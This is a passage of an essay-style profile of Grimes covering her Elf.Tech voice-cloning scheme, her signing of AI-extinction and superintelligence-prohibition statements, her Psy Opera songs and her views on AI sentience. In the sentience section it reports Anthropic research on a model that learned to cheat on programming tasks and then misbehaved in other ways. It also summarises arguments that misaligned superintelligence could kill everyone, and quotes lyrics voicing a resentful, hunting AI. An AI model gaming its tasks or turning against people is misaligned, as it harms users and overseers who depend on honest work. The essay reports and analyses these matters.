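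If users had made hundreds of songs a day, they would have passed 1,000 in less than two weeks. Leonard may have been thinking of converted vocals, since there were 15,000 of those in the first 24 days, or about 625 a day. Most people seem to have tried the voice for fun and never finished a song.

Listeners have been even less interested. In June 2026, The AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI music, counted 168 releases on GrimesAI's Spotify profile and about 38,000 monthly listeners, compared with 7.9 million for Grimes herself. The most popular release, "Hardcore", had 1.19 million streams after two years. At the same $4 per thousand streams, it would have earned about $4,800, and Grimes would get $2,400 of that. This is only an estimate, but songs with her cloned voice have probably made her very little money for a pop star.

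CreateSafe raised $4.6 million in November 2023, in a round led by the cryptocurrency investor Polychain Capital, and added Grimes to its advisory board. The company used Elf.Tech as the prototype for Triniti, a broader set of AI tools for musicians. It also licensed more than 200 GrimesAI songs for use in online videos and podcasts.

The service apparently still runs. The AI Musicpreneur described it in June 2026 as free and open to anyone, though the newest GrimesAI release it listed was from May 2024. Grimes told Interview that March that "we're publishing a white paper" on the scheme, which she called an economic experiment and "a pretty good business model". Payout figures would help people judge the business model, because the number of songs shows that fans like free software but is little evidence of whether they can earn a living with it.

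### Objections

Elf.Tech is limited as a model for other musicians because Grimes already had a large audience, owned the recordings she needed and did not need the income from the scheme. An unknown singer could offer the same terms and attract no users, because nobody would recognise the voice.

In early 2023 Grimes told Solana that gatekeepers in the arts were "purposefully limiting talent" and that established artists like her had more to lose if gatekeeping ended. Famous singers do have more to lose, but Elf.Tech didn't put her at much risk, since every song made with it had to credit and pay her. By 2026 she was less sure about ending gatekeeping. She told Okorafor that she felt "conflicted" about levelling the playing field and that people shouldn't have endless shortcuts.

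Elf.Tech adds little to the glut of AI-assisted songs on streaming services. Its users made about 1,000 songs in more than six months, while Deezer alone now receives many times that number of fully AI-generated tracks every day. Each Elf.Tech song also needs a person to sing it.

The effect on other singers is a more serious worry. If a star lets everyone copy her voice, record companies can ask new artists for the same permission, and a singer desperate for a first contract may not feel able to refuse. Producers may also hire fewer session singers, or hire them and credit somebody else. "Cold Touch" shows how this could happen, since Nesbitt sang it and GrimesAI got the featured credit. In 2024, 200 musicians, including Billie Eilish and Stevie Wonder, signed an open letter against using AI to replace human artists and devalue their work, which they called an "assault on human creativity".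 They also said that responsible uses of AI could help artists.

Grimes replies that the copying was going to happen anyway. "Everyone was cloning everyone's voice and suing each other," she told Interview, so she decided to let people use hers and share the money. In June 2026 she described the scheme as a way to feel free while this was going on. That explains why she did it, but it doesn't help a singer who wants to say no. A better defence of Elf.Tech is that it had the singer's consent and put a high price on her voice. Other singers can cite the 50% share in their own negotiations if they are free to refuse the deal, and that freedom depends more on laws like Tennessee's than on anything Grimes does.

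### "I actually don't use it in my music"

When Okorafor suggested in March 2026 that Grimes had experimented openly with generative AI in her music, Grimes answered, "I actually don't use it in my music." She said people had misunderstood her. Later in the conversation, she said the Chinese AI model DeepSeek had written some of the lyrics to her song "Deepseek".

Grimes also worked with the start-up Endel in 2020 on an app that makes AI lullabies, inspired by her baby son's sleep. In 2023 she used Elf.Tech on a demo remake of a track by the techno producer Richie Hawtin. Her October 2025 single "Artificial Angels" begins and ends with an AI voice whispering about being "hunted by something smarter than you" (Ragusa, 2025, *Grimes Reveals New Song “Artificial Angels” Written from the Perspective of AI*).

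The statement is false if you take it literally. She probably meant that she writes, sings and produces nearly all of her music without AI, which seems to be true. Letting fans copy her voice is also different from having a machine make her records. But the confusion is understandable, because in 2023 she said it was cool to be "fused" with a machine, and told TIME that she hoped to make an album in which the real Grimes faced off against an "AI-hive-mind-collective Grimes".

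Her taste in AI music had changed by the time "Artificial Angels" came out. She wrote then, in a post that Stereogum reprinted, that she was "opposed to ai music in some forms". Her objection was mostly that it had become boring. She complained that the apps had removed the strange glitches she used to enjoy and had become "slop oriented". She still thought AI was useful for experimental sounds, removing background noise and jokes.

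By March 2026 she also had a moral objection. She had planned to use AI in the video for the first song from her new album, *Psy Opera*, but decided she couldn't use AI dancers, even though she thought the video looked "way worse" without them. She said dancing is a fundamental form of human expression, like language and music, and she didn't want to discourage people from taking it up. When viewers assumed in October that AI had made the album's trailer, she replied that 70 people had worked on it for months, according to Stereogum's *Grimes Releases “Accelerando”* (2026).

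Her list also includes language, but DeepSeek wrote some of her lyrics. She explains that the AI art that moves her is an AI writing poetically or describing its own experience, and that she doesn't care about humans using generative AI. On that view, DeepSeek contributes to a song about itself, whereas an AI dancer just replaces a person. The distinction is reasonable, but it reflects poorly on Elf.Tech, which is mostly a way for humans to use generative AI.

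In June 2026, at the Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference in Aspen, Grimes urged artists to think of themselves as philosophers and poets. She said they were lucky to have "a great historical event that they can interpret", and that being able to write something truly new is rare. In 2020 she had told The New York Times that AI could replace humans creatively. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, predicted at the 2026 conference that audiences would tire of AI slop and look for services that carry only human music. A service that applied that rule strictly would have to exclude "Cold Touch" and "Deepseek".

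## Warnings of extinction: signed statements and Psy Opera, 2023 to 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023, five weeks after Grimes offered her voice to the public. Grimes was among the signatories of the statement, which reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Uproxx's *AI Enthusiast Grimes Acknowledges That Artificial Intelligence Poses A 'Risk Of Extinction'* found her signature notable because she had spent that spring promoting AI music. She had also said she would like people to keep using her voice after her death.

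### The Statement on AI Risk

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, headed the list of signatories. The chief executives Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic) came just below them. The Center for AI Safety divided the list into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and Grimes was in the second group, with Bill Gates and a US congressman. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) named her beside a former president of Estonia. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so it is unlikely that someone else added her name as a prank.

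Signing committed her to very little. As DW pointed out, the sentence doesn't specify the risks, their severity, the remedy or who should be responsible for it. It also gives no probability. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone can sign it as honestly as someone who thinks the chance is 90%, because a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to make the risk a priority. The Center also had a modest stated aim, which was to open up discussion. It wrote on the page hosting the *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

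An open letter two months earlier had gone further, calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk signed it, but Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance. Unlike the letter, though, the statement did not ask anyone to stop doing anything. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and then wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of what somebody believes, though Grimes has often repeated the warning since.

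Critics said the statement served the industry, because executives who warn that their product might end the world also advertise its power and draw attention away from the harm it does now. Altman's conduct made this easier to believe. He had been asking for regulation, yet DW reported that he had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, before partly backing down.

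Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, answered that governments and companies should deal with immediate risks such as misinformation and also prepare for later ones, since few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19. That answers the complaint about distraction. The complaint about advertising fits some signatories, but professors who study pandemics and climate change also signed, and they had no chatbot to sell. It fits Grimes badly, because although she had a stake in an AI singing app, warning that AI could cause human extinction is an odd way to promote it.

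### From a priority to a prohibition

TIME honoured Grimes at its AI Impact Awards in Dubai in February 2025 for her role in shaping the technology. Later that year she praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that engineers cannot choose exactly what goals a modern AI acquires in training, and that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live. The book calls for an international agreement to prevent anyone from building one.

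Grimes endorsed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on its website, in *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She wrote that this is "the last period of history where we are the dominant species", and that there is only a brief window to make decisions about the future. She said she sometimes forgets this until the authors' work reminds her that she is "a fool to dedicate my life to anything besides this question".

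This is strong praise, but it doesn't go as far as the title, because humans could lose their place as the dominant species without dying. Humans aren't dominant in the Culture, Grimes's favourite future, and they live very well there. Other endorsers addressed the thesis more explicitly. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, wrote that the authors make a compelling case that AI more capable than humans would almost certainly annihilate humanity. The retired general Jack Shanahan was sceptical that the current path leads to extinction but recommended the book anyway. Grimes said that the question is urgent and that the authors write well, but she didn't say how likely she thought extinction was.

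Grimes next signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which made a more definite demand. The Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the letter asking for a pause, published it on 22 October 2025. The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* listed Grimes among the artists, with Kate Bush and Stephen Fry. The signatories were unusually mixed politically and included Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations.

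The best evidence that this statement demands more is the list of people who did not sign it. Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, all signed in 2023, but Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported that none of them signed in 2025. Musk did not sign either. The organisers still quoted these men's past warnings about AI.

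The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This understates the proposal, because scientists might take decades to agree that superintelligence is safe, or never agree, and nobody could build it until they did. The statement also leaves open who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would measure public support, and how inspectors could tell that a system was about to become superintelligent.

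The signatories wanted different things from the delay. In TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked why companies couldn't build one tool to cure diseases and another for national security, instead of a single product that does everything. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Grimes strongly disagrees. She can sign because the prohibition has an end, and she is eager to see what comes after it.

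### "The most dangerous thing that is ever going to happen"

She explained this mixture of fear and longing in a conversation with Okorafor for Interview on 6 March 2026. She said AI "is the most dangerous thing that is ever going to happen" and "a bigger deal than Jesus". She meant its impact, which she expected to match or exceed that of monotheism taking over the Western world.

She particularly feared the military disaster she said she had been predicting for six years, though her remarks from 2019 and 2020 support only a milder version of that claim. She didn't explain how the disaster would happen. An army could lose control of its AI, or keep control and use it to kill enormous numbers of people, and a safety test that prevents the first wouldn't prevent the second. In the same conversation she defended her old suggestion of fighting wars with drones, saying that far fewer people would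 die. That may be true of a given battle, but a government that doesn't have to send its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war.

As remedies, she wanted people to train better politicians and do something about lobbying and super PACs, the American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money. She also took back her earlier claim that capitalism is the best system in the world. She then stopped herself because she isn't a US citizen, and her publicist interrupted to say he didn't want to deal with news of her deportation.

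Grimes also blamed people who refuse to have anything to do with AI. Because they stay away, she argued, "we have OpenAI and Grok and scarier, less safe labs" (Grok is the chatbot made by Musk's xAI). "We need to support companies like Anthropic," she said. The history doesn't really support her argument, since Musk helped found OpenAI and later founded xAI, both times because AI worried him. It is at least as likely that worried people have created more AI companies by getting involved. She might still be right that a careful company is better than a careless one, but she gave Okorafor little evidence about which companies are careful.

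### Can you back both a prohibition and Anthropic?

Grimes called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and, less than five months later, called for supporting Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to develop it. Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI models in the world, and its chief executive did not sign the Statement on Superintelligence.

The two positions are consistent if the prohibition is her first choice and Anthropic is her second. No government had imposed the prohibition, and it matters who is winning the race while it continues. Someone can campaign for every country to give up nuclear weapons and still prefer that careful countries have them rather than reckless ones. The statement also leaves companies free to build AI that falls short of superintelligence, so she could support what Anthropic sells today and want the law to stop it from going further.

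Let *s* be the chance that a careful company builds superintelligence first, *c* the chance that its version kills everyone, and *r* the chance that a reckless rival's version does. If somebody builds it, the total risk is *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *r*. If *c* is 10% and *r* is 30%, supporters who raise the careful company's chance of winning from 20% to 30% lower the total risk from 26% to 24%. These numbers are invented, but lowering the risk of human extinction by two percentage points would be worth a lot of effort.

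If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, *c* and *r* are both close to 100%, and it makes almost no difference who wins. The "anyone" in their title includes careful companies. Grimes's money, even when it goes to a careful company, would then mostly bring about sooner the superintelligence she wants to outlaw, and a richer industry would be better able to fight a prohibition.

The first reading is more plausible, because she has never said that a careful company would fail, but it means that she can't accept the whole argument of the book she endorsed. She also didn't mention the prohibition to Okorafor, which makes it harder to believe that it was her first choice. In October 2026 she told the comedian Adam Friedland that some young people on "the AI safety side" had given her "a good talking to" and that their criticism was valid. AceShowbiz's *Grimes Says New Album Psyopera Is About 'Psyops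 I Went Through'* (2026) quotes her as saying that artists should still be "at ground zero of the singularity", the point when AI begins to transform the world in ways no one can predict.

### Are the machines sentient?

Okorafor told Grimes she knew AIs weren't sentient. "I honestly think they are," Grimes replied, then said she might have "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions people develop while talking to chatbots. She called AIs "untethered minds" with "human thoughts and human words". She was making *First Contact*, a documentary about machine consciousness, and its main source was a woman Grimes described as one of the world's top machine psychologists.

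Her evidence was mostly the models' own statements. She said that some of them "think they're conscious" and that they get traumatised and then heal. But a language model learns from vast amounts of writing in which people describe their feelings, so it would probably describe feelings whether or not it had any. Companies also influence how their models describe themselves. *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society* (Yildirim, 2026) reported Suleyman's complaint that Anthropic trains its model Claude to believe that it is conscious and entitled to rights, which he thinks could make AI impossible to control. Suleyman works for a competitor, and Amodei has said only that he is open to the idea that AI could become conscious. Still, if training can affect a model's answer this much, both claims and denials of consciousness are weak evidence.

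Her claims about behaviour had better support. Grimes said that if Claude feels it has to do bad things, it comes to see itself as "a bad entity" and works less well, but that cheating affects it less when it knows there is a good reason. Anthropic researchers reported something similar in November 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways too, and telling it during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of this other misbehaviour. The result is useful for safety and doesn't require the model to feel anything.

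Grimes drew a lesson from this that she considers both moral and practical. It is "really, really crucial", she said, for AIs to trust that we won't do bad things to them. In 2022 she had hoped that AI would value humans for creating it, and now she thought humans would also have to behave well. This is a better argument, since people can at least control their own behavior. But kindness makes us safer only if the AI is disposed to return it, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that engineers can create such a disposition. If the machines are sentient, there is a strong case for treating them well even if doing so makes us no safer.

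Her hope for the future had changed little since the Fridman interview. She again recommended the Culture novels and said she hoped people would one day share their lives with "superintelligent creatures who think differently from us". She was sad that people saw AI so one-dimensionally, when it could solve medicine and physics.

### The songs

"Artificial Angels" came out in October 2025, the same month as the Statement on Superintelligence. Unlike the statement, which is a petition, the song is a threat, narrated by an AI that hunts people. Grimes discussed it on *Doomscroll*, the artist Joshua Citarella's podcast, along with the role of art in periods of political change. One listener commented that the pair were "daintily musing" about the avant-garde guiding AI, and that dealing with AI through a pop album looked bad to ordinary people. Other musicians had made similar criticisms of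 her in 2019. The complaint is fair about tone, but a song can reach people who would never read an open letter.

Stereogum's description of her next album, *Psy Opera*, as a concept album about the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity is only partly right. It relies on what she told Interview about one track, "The Light Ages", in which a narrator promises to write humanity's story when human hearts stop beating. She had been thinking about people who boast that they are "building gods", and wanted to ask them, "Why do you automatically assume you're so much lesser?" She argued that humans made AI and give up their responsibility when they act as if nobody did. This view is very different from that of the girl group that told people to submit. She also said that "we might really go extinct, for a number of reasons", and hoped that an AI on good terms with humans would use human DNA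 to make more people later.

The album's press release, which McAdory quotes, lists a wider range of subjects, including immoral wars, "a bad ex" and the importance of religion. Grimes told Friedland that she didn't think the album was mostly about AI: "It's about the human response." The title combines opera with psyops, military slang for operations that manipulate what people think.

The trailer puts AI at the centre. *Grimes is Making Music For the End Times* (Boisvert, 2026) describes its images of war and industry, and a large book with a crucifix made of computer parts on it. In a voice-over that rewrites the Bible, Grimes says that man made God in his image and that "on the first day, God created the large language model". This doesn't suggest a clear policy, but it fits her complaint about people who think they are building gods.

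The first single, "Accelerando", followed on 9 October 2026. Stereogum called it a "huge, sweeping, apocalyptic dance track". It opens by rhyming "Oppenheimer Barbie" with "American lobotomy". Grimes told McAdory that it was "honestly probably the worst song on the album", though she otherwise considered the album a work of genius. Many people in the crowd at her Brooklyn show that weekend were wary of her. McAdory attributed this to Grimes's former alliance with Musk and her habit of appeasing the "machine gods", so three years of signing warnings had apparently not changed her reputation much.

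"Deepseek" reveals more about what she believes. Stereogum's *Grimes Shares AI-Assisted Song* (2026) reported that she released it on 20 November together with a song called "Killing God With Computers". DeepSeek's part of the lyrics came from a viral poem by the chatbot, according to AceShowbiz's *Grimes Premieres 'DEEPSEEK' Ballad Arranged by Billy Corgan From Upcoming Album PSYOPERA* (2026), which was itself written with AI assistance. Corgan, the singer of the Smashing Pumpkins, arranged the song for orchestra. Grimes sings as the chatbot, which tells its makers, "If I were alive, I'd resent you", because they built it to want things and then blamed it for wanting them, and later offers to eat their world.

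She cried while writing it. She said that AI "feels like how women feel on the internet", and that the line "Just let me think" reminded her of how much trouble she gets into for thinking honestly. Her reaction is moving, but it is evidence more about Grimes than about DeepSeek. The song's opening line implies that its narrator isn't alive, and science fiction has featured resentful machines for a century, so a chatbot has plenty to imitate. The song is still quite effective as a warning, because an AI that acts resentful could be dangerous whether or not it feels resentment.

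*Psy Opera* is not out yet. In March Grimes said it wasn't quite finished, and the album still had no official release date when "Deepseek" came out. In *Grimes verrät, warum ihr neues Album keine Songs über Elon Musk enthält* (2026), Viply expects it in 2027.

### The argument about Claudia

Two days before "Deepseek" came out, Grimes quarrelled with Musk on X about a fully AI-generated influencer called Claudia. Musk had shared a video of Claudia performing and written that "super intelligence will hack your limbic system", the part of the brain most associated with emotion. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Short Circuits After Grimes Calls Out His Obsession*, quotes her reply. She said the fixation on fake women "feels like cope", and that Claudia was "an alien creature" who is "both blessed and haunted by the entirety of ancestral memory". She thought it was wrong to sexualise a species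 that cannot have sex and reduce it to "a sex slave".

Grimes objected to Claudia largely on Claudia's own behalf, where many people would object on behalf of women, or of the lonely men who might fall for her. "Ancestral memory" is a poetic but fairly accurate description of training on human writing. But Claudia is a character, and her makers may well use separate programs for her face, voice and songs, so even someone who believes that chatbots are sentient would have to say which of these programs is the alien creature.

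Grimes didn't take up Musk's remark about hacking people's emotions, though an AI that can manipulate people is a more obvious danger than one that people insult. She urged him to confront his responsibility to society and be "the king we all wish he was". If he were magnanimous, she said, he could win back the Mandate of Heaven, the right to rule that Chinese tradition grants to just emperors. A year earlier she had signed a statement that would give the public a say over superintelligence, but now she was asking the head of an AI company to be a better ruler. Musk replied that he didn't want to be king, and that the Mandate of Heaven belonged to his rocket.
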